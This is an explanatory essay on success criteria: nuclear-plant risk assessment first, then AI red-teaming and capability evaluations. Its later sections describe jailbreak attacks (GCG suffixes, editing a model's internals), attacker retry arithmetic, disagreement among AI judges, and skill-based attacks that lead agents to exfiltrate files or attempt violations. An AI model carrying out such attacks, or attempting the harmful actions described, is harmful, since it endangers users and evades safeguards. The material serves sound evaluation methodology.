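| Storage tank depleted | 9.43 | 8.35 | 8.24 |
| Cladding at damage temperature | 13.53 | 11.80 | 11.68 |

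One valve kept the core from overheating for as long as the storage tank could supply the pump. Damage occurred after 11 hours or more because the NRC chose not to include *recirculation*, the reuse of water that has collected at the bottom of the containment building, in the simulations. Whether recirculation works is a separate question, with its own equipment requirements.

The result also depends on the threshold used for core damage. In two of the three simulations, the water fell below the top of the fuel after about an hour and 40 minutes, then recovered before the fuel had heated up much. An analyst who used a water level below the top of the fuel as the surrogate for core damage would have concluded from these two runs that one valve was not enough.

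Even this result could change if the operators switched off the main coolant pumps. Exelon, a plant owner, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, asked the NRC to consider crews who do this, as their procedures direct. When the NRC repeated the second simulation with the pumps off after ten minutes, the core stayed under water until 9.26 hours, after the tank had run out, and damage followed at 11.47 hours.

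The NRC changed its criterion in six SPAR models from two valves to one, the number that the owners' PRAs for those plants already required.

### Why the pump mattered at Byron

Surry's high-pressure pumps can inject water at up to 17.65 megapascals (MPa), and the relief valve opens at 16.2 MPa, so the pumps can keep feeding the reactor even when one valve doesn't lower the pressure much. Byron has two kinds of pump that might be able to do this. Its charging pumps can inject at up to 17.9 MPa, but its safety injection pumps only at up to 10.7 MPa.

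In the NRC's model of Byron, either kind of pump had counted as enough to prevent damage if two relief valves worked. For its 2016 report, the NRC again simulated the loss of DC bus 111, which also disables one of the relief valves. With the remaining valve and a charging pump, the core survived in all five simulations, including two in which the operators never started feed and bleed by hand. With a safety injection pump instead, the core was damaged after about two hours.

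In one of the failed cases, the safety injection pump started after 21 minutes. By 46 minutes, the reactor's pressure had risen above the pump's limit and the flow stopped. The NRC tried giving the valve 20% more capacity and, separately, having the operators act after 10 minutes instead of 20, but neither change prevented core damage. Opening two valves after 20 minutes did prevent it, but that was a single run, and an earlier EPRI study had predicted failure in about 20% of such cases.

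The NRC therefore proposed that, for accidents without a pipe break, one charging pump and one valve would be enough, but a plant with no working charging pump would get no credit for feed and bleed, however many valves it had. The old criterion had been too strict about charging pumps and perhaps too lenient about the other kind. The right number of valves depends on the pump, so arguing about the number alone could not have shown this.

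For small pipe breaks, the proposal kept two ways to prevent damage, either a charging pump with one valve or a safety injection pump with two. The second requirement may still be too strict. In two simulations of small breaks, a safety injection pump with only one valve also prevented damage, because the break helped to lower the pressure.

### Accumulators and control rod pumps

The 2011 report led to other relaxations. One concerned *accumulators*, pressurized tanks that empty into the reactor by themselves when its pressure falls. After a large pipe break at Surry, the SPAR model had required a low-pressure pump and two accumulators. The NRC simulated different combinations of equipment, with these results for a break six inches across:

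| Working equipment | Result in the early phase |
|---|---|
| One low-pressure pump | Damage after 10 minutes |
| One high-pressure pump | Damage after 17 minutes |
| Low-pressure pump and one accumulator | No damage; cladding peaks at 990 K |
| Low-pressure pump and high-pressure pump | No damage; cladding peaks at 774 K |
| High-pressure pump and one accumulator | No damage; cladding peaks at 592 K |

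Any two of one accumulator, one high-pressure pump and one low-pressure pump were enough at first. The accumulator and high-pressure pump alone would not be enough later, because Surry needs a low-pressure pump for recirculation. The NRC kept the requirement for a low-pressure pump and replaced the requirement for two accumulators with either one accumulator or one high-pressure pump.

A larger break can require less equipment. When the largest pipe broke completely, the low-pressure pump prevented damage alone because the reactor lost pressure so fast that the pump could inject almost at once. With a four-inch break, the same pump could not prevent damage even with one accumulator. PRAs commonly apply one criterion to a whole category of breaks, and by convention large breaks start at six inches. If the category had started at four inches, the relaxed criterion would have counted some accidents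 that damage the core as successes.

The remaining changes applied to boiling-water reactors like Peach Bottom, which have small pumps that supply water to the control rod drives. After a shutdown, one of these pumps delivers about 110 gallons a minute at high pressure and two deliver about 210, compared with 5,000 from the plant's main high-pressure injection system. The NRC simulated a relief valve that opens by mistake and stays open. When two control rod drive pumps were used, with the second starting after 20 minutes, the cladding temperature peaked at 830 K.

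With no high-pressure water, the cladding peaked at only 1,212 K because the open valve lowered the pressure enough for the low-pressure pumps to inject. The control rod pumps therefore widened the margin in this accident but weren't needed to prevent damage, at least if damage is defined as reaching 1,478 K. The NRC then credited two control rod pumps as enough when a larger high-pressure system has worked at first, and one late in an accident.

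### Changes the NRC did not make

The NRC did not adopt every change that its simulations supported. It kept the existing criterion for medium-sized pipe breaks at Surry, although the simulations suggested that this criterion could be refined.

For blackouts, the obstacle was another assumption in the SPAR models, that the core is damaged once the plant's batteries run out, which at Surry takes four hours. In one MELCOR simulation, the pump that supplies the steam generators was lost at four hours along with the batteries, yet the cladding did not reach the damage temperature until almost 11 hours. This result does not by itself justify giving the crew more time in the SPAR models, because operators need battery power to work the circuit breakers that reconnect the plant to the grid. MELCOR can't calculate whether a crew could restore power without batteries.

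Changing this assumption would hardly have changed the total core damage frequency for internal events in the Surry model, even if more time had allowed the crew to prevent damage every time. Blackout sequences with small seal leaks, a working supply to the steam generators and no stuck valve made up less than 0.05% of that total.

The NRC's 2020 report on Duane Arnold, a boiling-water reactor, again examined the control rod pumps. It concluded that one pump, at the increased flow available after a shutdown, is enough to maintain the water level, and that two can support cooling the reactor all the way to cold shutdown. The NRC listed this increased flow as a possible addition to its models.

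The same report covers the portable equipment that US plants had to provide after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The core survived in every simulated loss of grid power that included injection from this equipment, which the NRC took as confirmation that its models should include the equipment. The simulations show that the equipment is enough if a crew connects it in time and it works. The rest of the PRA covers how often that would happen.

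### Carrying a result over to other plants

A simulation can settle a dispute over equipment only as far as people trust it. After the NRC had finished much of the Byron work, someone raised a concern that MELCOR might not track the mass of water correctly under certain conditions. The analysts repeated several runs with the suspect feature turned off. Most event times moved by minutes and a few by about an hour, but the main conclusions held. The analysts also varied other assumptions, such as the reactor's power and the heat left in the fuel after shutdown, which often made little difference to whether the core survived.

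It is harder to be sure that a result for one plant applies to another. The NRC extended the one-valve criterion from Surry to plants with similar high-pressure pumps, large steam generators and a thermal power of no more than 2,900 megawatts. These plants have ten reactors in total. The simulation at higher power covers the power limit, but the NRC acknowledged that it had not examined other differences, especially the type of steam generator. The type could matter because the water in the steam generators determines how long the plant has before it depends on feed and bleed. In a Byron simulation, shutting the reactor down about 15 seconds earlier left more water in the steam generators and delayed core damage by 50 minutes.

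The NRC described Byron Unit 1 as broadly similar to 19 other reactors, but warned that analysts should consider differences in design, operation and licensing before applying the Byron results to other reactors. It also said that it meant its calculations for its own models, not for owners' licensing applications.

The two reactors of the South Texas Project are on that list, and their owner has run its own analysis. In *Bleed & Feed with One Pressurizer PORV Investigation*, Li explains that the plant's PRA originally required at least one high-pressure injection train and two relief valves. After new guidelines and analyses from Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, the requirement rose to one charging pump, two injection trains and two valves. Li cites the Byron result but also uses a new MAAP simulation of South Texas, which supports reducing the two valves to one while keeping the charging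 pump and both injection trains. The owner and the NRC would then agree that one valve is enough, but the South Texas criterion would still require more pumps than Byron's.

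## How many attempts count, and how reliable success must be

An analyst doing a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has to decide whether cooling the reactor core takes both relief valves or just one. Evaluators of AI models similarly have to decide how many attempts to count and how many must succeed. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. If it succeeds on two runs out of ten, a team could record a success, a failure or a score of 20%.

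### Three ways to score repeated attempts

Suppose that a model completes a particular task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Then

P(success on a single attempt) = p

P(success on at least one of K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

P(success on all K attempts) = p^K

The valve formulas also apply here, with attempts in place of valves. Because a test contains many tasks, the evaluator calculates the chosen quantity for each task and then averages the results. Averaging p first and putting that average into the formula gives a different answer unless every task has the same p.

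In a hypothetical example, Model A has a 20% chance of success on every task, while Model B always succeeds on 20% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| At least one of 2 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| At least one of 10 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Both of 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| All of 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.20 |

Models A and B succeed equally often on single attempts. A team that counts any success in ten attempts would report that A is far more capable, while a team that requires ten successes out of ten would report that A can do almost nothing and that B is the greater concern.

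A and B are the extreme cases. If a model's average on single attempts is m, its any-of-K score lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^K, and its all-of-K score lies between m^K and m. Where each score falls in its range depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. For example, a model that averages 0.20 on single attempts could have an any-of-10 score anywhere from 0.20 to 0.89.

The formulas also assume that attempts are independent. If the evaluator sets the model to always choose the most likely word, ten attempts give nearly the same answer, so repetition barely raises the chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure would succeed more often than the formulas predict.

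A short test can also miss what a long campaign would achieve. If the chance of success is 1% per attempt, a model will fail all ten runs of a short test about 90% of the time and look as if it cannot do the task. Over 392 attempts, the same model has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

### 392 responses against one

In one published comparison, one way of getting round a model's safeguards scored 0.89 and another scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the researchers had counted successes differently for the two methods. For the method that scored 0.89, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 model settings. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled only on that one. For the other method, the researchers generated one response to each request, and the judge ruled on it.

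The first method may have been more effective, as the researchers concluded, but these two numbers are not enough to establish that. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response would nearly always succeed under the first count and nearly always fail under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would give the second method 392 chances as well, which was possible because it had produced 500 successive versions of each request.

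To find out how much the counting alone contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 requests on two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and took 49 responses per request at each of several randomness settings. The single-response success rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness. More randomness made success less likely for many requests but raised the chance for others from practically none to a small one, so the model became less like B and more like A.

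They also took the 160 requests from an earlier study whose harmfulness they had questioned and sent each one, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for single responses from that model. That study had also tested 17 methods of getting round safeguards, with about 50 chances per request. The best method reached 88%, but most scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Even so, these results don't show that a method that needs 50 chances to reach 60% works better than repeating the request 50 times.

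Researchers sometimes use the same name for scores that count success differently. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one variant of a method succeeds. Others use it for the highest success rate that any single variant achieves over all the requests. Suppose one variant works only on half of the requests and a second works only on the other half. The first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

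When a team reports the best variant, luck can also inflate the score. Suppose a team tries 50 variants on 100 requests each, and every variant has a true success rate of 20%. If the results are independent, the highest score will be about 29% on average. If the team tested the winning variant again on new requests, its score would average 20%.

### Google DeepMind's rescored evaluation

Developers also have to choose how many attempts to allow in capability tests. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on an evaluation of AI research and development when its model had one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

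For comparison, a model with a 15% chance of success on every task would reach 0.73 with eight independent attempts. If some tasks were harder than others, it would need more than eight. This is a rough guide because the calculation assumes each attempt either succeeds or fails, while tests of this kind may give partial credit.

An engineer can often run a model several times and keep the best result, so for research work the higher score may be closer to the model's practical value. That depends on how hard it is to recognise a good result. Picking the best of eight versions of a program is easy if the engineer can measure which runs fastest, but extra attempts save much less work when checking an answer takes as long as producing one.

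Anthropic once gave a different reason for counting several attempts. It planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved to succeed much more often. On this view, a rare success is an early warning, even if the model is still too unreliable to use. But a model with exactly a 10% chance of success on each try would pass this test only 65% of the time, and it would take 29 tries to raise that to 95%.

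### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR fixes the success rate and reports the length of task a model can complete at that rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the measure behind METR's well-known chart, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human, and the model may work much faster.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do most of its software tasks and times them. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

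P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any reliability r, in the form that METR (2026) uses:

horizon at r = h × (1/r − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it comes from the same runs and curve as the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for recent models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026. The table shows three of these models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

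| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |

So there are at least two answers to how long a task Claude Mythos Preview can do, about 17 hours and about 3 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks unreliable because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The problem extends beyond this model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

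Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, because its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. From these figures, the two curves cross at tasks of about two and a quarter hours, where both models should succeed about 73% of the time. The intervals overlap too much to establish which model is better at either level, but if one team used the central estimates at 50% and another used those at 80%, they would rank the models in opposite orders.

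Neither horizon shows how a model would do with repeated attempts. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an even chance of success, the model's score is 0.50 when it gets one attempt per task, 0.67 when at least one of ten attempts must succeed, and 0.33 when all ten must. If each attempt at every task had an even chance, the single-attempt score would still be 0.50, but the other two would be 0.999 and 0.001.

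A model that fails a task every time in a small number of runs may still be able to do it. If it has a 10% chance of success on each run, it will fail six runs in a row more than half the time.

### How much reliability to ask for

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low and arbitrary bar. He argues that a model that completes nearly all of METR's tasks at that level could still improve a lot at 80%, and even more at 95%. He is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what work someone could hand over unchecked. But a stricter level may not change the outlook much. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in very similar ways, and Metavert puts the doubling time at about 129 days. At that rate, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would reach 17.4 hours in about ten and a half months. Two teams that set the same danger threshold in hours, one at 50% and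 one at 80%, would then disagree for less than a year about whether models had crossed it.

Measured horizons are not available at still higher reliability levels, but extending the fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives about 27 minutes at 95% and between three and four minutes at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

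*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes, whereas in METR's formula, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that range, a small increase in the required reliability could cut the horizon from half an hour to a couple of minutes.

Another option is to require the reliability that people achieve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But the measure is extremely sensitive to how well the testers did. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from one result, a horizon of over 800,000 years. If well-motivated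 people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes.

Human attempts also affect the ordinary horizons. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, but it counts a model's failures against it. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the human failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so this choice affects the trend much less than it affects any single model's horizon.

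Two horizons can be far apart even at the same reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate 80% horizons for real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Both are far below Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours on METR's tasks. The difference in tasks may explain the gap, because METR's are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while everyday work is messier.

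### Matching the count to the threat

Any-of-K scoring, which counts a task as solved if at least one of K attempts succeeds, suits an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a success. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can run a model a thousand times and test each result. If one attempt works, the 999 failures waste only time and money. For a threat like this, a single-attempt score can make a model look much safer than it is.

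An attacker who cannot check answers loses most of the advantage of making many attempts. If they pick one of 392 answers at random, it is no more likely to be right than the average answer. In the study with 392 responses, the scoring program chose the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using it in place of the judge lowered the success rate only modestly, but the researchers had trained the program and the judge in the same way on similar data, so the two would tend to agree. An attacker who could check an answer only with a difficult laboratory experiment would not have this help.

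When a single failure has serious consequences, the single-attempt rate is a better guide. If one wrong step inside a company's network sets off an alarm and locks the attacker out, it doesn't matter that the tenth try would have worked. An operation may also need a model to get many things right in a row, which calls for an all-of-K count. In Metavert's example, a chain of twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time.

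Many threats fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and gets the attacker caught with probability d, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is

P(success before being caught) = p / (p + d)

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.02 of succeeding, an attacker who is never caught can keep trying and will eventually succeed. If each attempt also has a probability d of being caught, the chance of succeeding first is 67% when d is 0.01 and 17% when d is 0.10. A team that reports 2% and a team that reports near-certainty may therefore agree about the model and differ only in how likely they think an attacker is to be caught.

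Under an any-of-K criterion, the attacker needs only one success in K attempts, so the safeguards must block all K. A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts has only a 2% chance of blocking 392 in a row. The attempts can come from different people. If 1,000 people each try once with a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed on average, so limiting attempts per account does little against a harm that needs only one success.

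## Who or what judges that an attempt succeeded

Someone or something has to decide which attempts succeeded. A program can check whether a model copied a protected file. A written answer to a harmful request is harder to judge, because it may be a partial refusal, an obvious joke or instructions that would not work.

### What each kind of judge counts

The simplest judge is a word list. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests one with 37 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A program counts the attack as a success if the response contains none of them. Gibberish can therefore count as a success, and a complete set of harmful instructions counts as a refusal if it includes "never", which is on the list.

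A *classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, and its criterion comes from that training. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses both the request and the response to label the response safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier, part of a set of tests for harmful behaviour, checks for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. OpenAI's Moderation service uses only the response and has no category for misinformation, so it may not flag a convincing fake news story.

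Evaluators can also have a general-purpose AI model judge attempts using written instructions, called a *rubric*. Some rubrics are a single instruction to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Others have detailed rules, for instance that a request for malicious software is met only if the response contains actual code.

Human judges can consider more of the context, but what they can verify depends on what they know. Wan and colleagues noticed that someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

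Choosing a judge means choosing a criterion for success, but researchers often don't state that criterion. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on *red teaming* (testing an AI model by attacking it). Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judging model, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined approaches. Classifiers were the most common judges, used in 39 papers, followed by AI models given instructions in 35, word lists in 14 and people in 13. The review covers major academic venues up to June 2025 and leaves out most company reports, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

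### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by applying eight judges from these papers to identical responses. They used two attacks to try to make two of Meta's open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, answer 520 harmful requests from a published list. One attack, GCG, adds a string of characters that an automated search found to weaken refusals. The other alters the model's internal workings so that it stops refusing.

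The first author then labelled all 1,040 responses to the GCG attack by hand and counted 48 successes. The table gives the success rate according to the human labels and according to each judge. A *miss* is a labelled success that the judge rejected, and a *false alarm* is a labelled failure that it accepted.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
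| Word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

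The rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, although the judges agreed about most responses. All eight rejected 918 of the 1,040 and accepted 10. They disagreed about the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 labelled successes. When successes are rare, judges can agree on nine responses in ten and still disagree about most of the successes.

Even with a single judge, the success rate can depend on the cutoff. One of the GPT-4o judges rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. Its overall success rate is 4.6% if a rating of 3 or more counts as a success, and 1.3% if only a 5 counts, as in some published work. Another judge used scales from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff Wan and colleagues used, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 10.

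Two automated judges ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders, although human labels showed the models to be about equally vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 3 a lower attack success rate than Llama 2 (1.9% against 4.4%), while OpenAI Moderation gave it a higher one (7.7% against 3.5%). Only the second difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Still, a team that used only one of these judges could have published either ranking, depending on which it chose.

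Results were much more consistent across judges when the difference between attacks was large. The attack on the model's internals had success rates between about 66% and 97%, far higher than GCG's under every judge. The size of the gap varied by judge, from 58 to 91 percentage points on Llama 3.

One author assigned all the human labels, so a "miss" in the table is a disagreement with that person. The author finalized the written criterion before labelling these responses and could not see the judges' verdicts, which guards against some bias. But another annotator might have labelled some responses differently, and Wan and colleagues describe the labels as a reference point, not the truth.

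### Compliance, consequence and error

Wan and colleagues distinguish two things a judge might assess. *Instruction compliance* is whether the model did what the request asked, and *harmful consequence* is whether the output could cause harm. Bomb-making instructions that would not work comply with the request but may be harmless. The word list measures neither directly, though it comes closer to measuring compliance. Llama Guard 3 focuses more on whether the text itself is unsafe.

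The author mixed the two when labelling attempts, depending on how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, an attempt succeeded if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would fail. For fake news or insults, the output also had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke did not count. The author labelled one attempt a failure because the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce.

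Some gaps between judges come from differences in what their criteria cover. Of the 35 successes that OpenAI Moderation missed, 23 were responses to requests for misinformation, which it has no category for. Wan and colleagues also tried a toxic-language classifier but left it out of the comparison. It flagged three responses, none of them among the 48 successes, because harmful instructions are usually polite.

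Other disagreements are errors by the judge. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the author had labelled failures, and 32 of those contained standard refusal phrases. Most were refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. No sensible definition of a successful attack includes a refusal, so OpenAI Moderation was wrong here, probably because the refusals named the weapon.

Giving judges the same rubric removes some differences in criteria, but the judges can still make errors. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight AI models use the same rubric to label the same 900 responses as refusing, evading, complying or gibberish. The share labelled as complying ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across the models. Three small models accounted for most of the spread, and without them the highest rate was about twice the lowest.

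The small models tended to label compliant answers as evasive. The rubric described evasion as retreating into fiction, role play or disclaimers without giving harmful detail. Many of the attacks asked for harmful instructions inside a story, and the small models seem to have based their labels on the story rather than the instructions. Bin Safi's reference judge found 26 compliant answers to requests framed as fiction. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models, labelled none of them compliant, while a larger model labelled all 26 compliant.

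A high rate of agreement with a reference judge can hide a judge's failure to recognize compliant answers. On a second set of 900 responses, Llama-3.1-8B labeled none of them compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0%. Refusals made up 71.6% of the set, so a judge that always answered "refuse" would have agreed nearly as often. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, which takes no extra effort and would have exposed the problem.

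Even a written rubric leaves some cases undecided. When asked how to steal card data, some models explained how to protect it, and the rubric did not specify whether this was a refusal or an evasion. After Bin Safi ruled that it was an evasion, the share of responses that one judge counted as non-refusals rose by 8.9 percentage points, while the share counted as complying barely changed. A team that defines success as "did not refuse" would therefore have reported a more vulnerable model after the ruling, but a team that requires compliance would not.

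### Correcting for judge error

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true success criterion that it stands in for. The judge is a surrogate, much as cladding temperature is for core damage. If evaluators know how often the judge goes wrong, they can calculate how far its errors shift the reported rate. The calculation needs three quantities:

- α is the share of responses that truly meet the criterion.
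- TPR, the *true positive rate*, is the share of those responses that the judge counts as successes.
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of all other responses that the judge counts as successes.

True successes make up a share α of the responses, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. The rest make up 1 − α, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction FPR of those. The attack success rate that the evaluator should expect to report is the sum:

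E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The judge must therefore have a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and rates of 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. With 1,000 responses from each system, the judge would count 460 successes for the first (380 real and 80 false) and 600 for the second (450 real and 150 false).

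| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 500 | 500 |
| True successes that the judge accepts | 380 | 450 |
| Failures that the judge accepts | 80 | 150 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system. Most of its mistakes on A are misses, which lower the reported rate, while most on B are false alarms, which raise it. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems would not reveal this difference. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from practice, a study in which two judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

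Solving the equation for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B, so the 14-point gap disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and adapts it for AI judges. Evaluators estimate the two error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

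The correction fails if the judge accepts failures as often as it accepts successes. TPR − FPR is then zero, and the verdicts carry no information about which responses succeeded. If the two rates are close but not equal, dividing by their small difference magnifies errors in the estimates.

A small calibration set also leaves a wide margin of error. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies a 95% margin of about nine percentage points either way for systems A and B, even with unlimited test responses. Sometimes it is better to ignore the AI judge and have people label a random sample of the test responses. By the same analysis, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the corrected score can be more precise than a score based on the same number of human labels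 alone.

The most serious problem arises when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one system and apply them to another. In Wan and colleagues' counts for Llama 2, OpenAI Moderation accepted 7 of the 22 labelled successes and 11 of the 498 failures, so its TPR was about 0.32 and its FPR about 0.02. Applying those rates to its raw score of 7.7% on Llama 3 gives a "corrected" rate of 18.5%, while the human labels give 5.0%. The correction moves the estimate much further from the human figure because the judge's FPR was about three times as high on Llama 3.

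*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such shifts are common. The study collected 6,642 human labels and found that the accuracy of four judges varied with the attack, the model under attack and the subject of the request. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. These figures are probably lower than the judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, which left out refusals that are easy to classify. The labels also measure whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work.

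False alarms matter even more when any one of several attempts can count as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts only 1% of failures and its errors are independent, it would almost certainly accept at least one of 392 attempts on a model that never complied. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on many attempts had the highest raw success rate, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false alarms.

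This kind of correction cannot reconcile two different criteria. If one team's annotators label compliance and another's label harmful consequences, each team will recover its own α, and the two values may differ even if both corrections are perfect.

### Attempts that had no effect

When testing agents, the judge must also decide whether a forbidden action counts if it fails. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 263 *skills*, packages of instructions and code that users can download from public marketplaces. Each could lead the agent to do something harmful, such as sending private files to an outside server. The agents worked in a sandbox that replaced outside services with harmless imitations. Because no real harm could occur, the criterion counted an attempted dangerous action even if the sandbox blocked it.

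Three AI judges applied this criterion to the same runs and got different results. The table shows how often each judge found dangerous behaviour in four models on the 124 tasks where the danger depended on context.

| Model under test | Judge: GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 38.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 33.9% | 39.5% |
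| GLM 5.1 | 33.1% | 25.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 25.8% | 21.8% |

Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 often treated failed or imitation actions as harmless, although its instructions were to count them. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes did the same. A more basic problem was that it used no tools in 64.5% of its completed judgements, so in those cases it did not open the files that recorded what the agent had done. Gemini 3 Flash was also the only judge to rate GPT-5.4 as more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

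Claude Haiku's verdicts were errors under the rules of *OpenSkillRisk*, but many would be correct under those of other tests. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that the agent carries out, not blocked actions. *Workerville* (2026) likewise scores an agent as safe if it prepares a destructive operation but never completes it.

The rate of attempted violations can be much higher than the rate of violations that take effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in one condition, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted a violation 82% of the time and a violation took effect 41% of the time, across the same runs. The higher rate is better evidence of what the model would do if the protections around it failed, and the lower rate is better evidence of how the model and its protections perform together.

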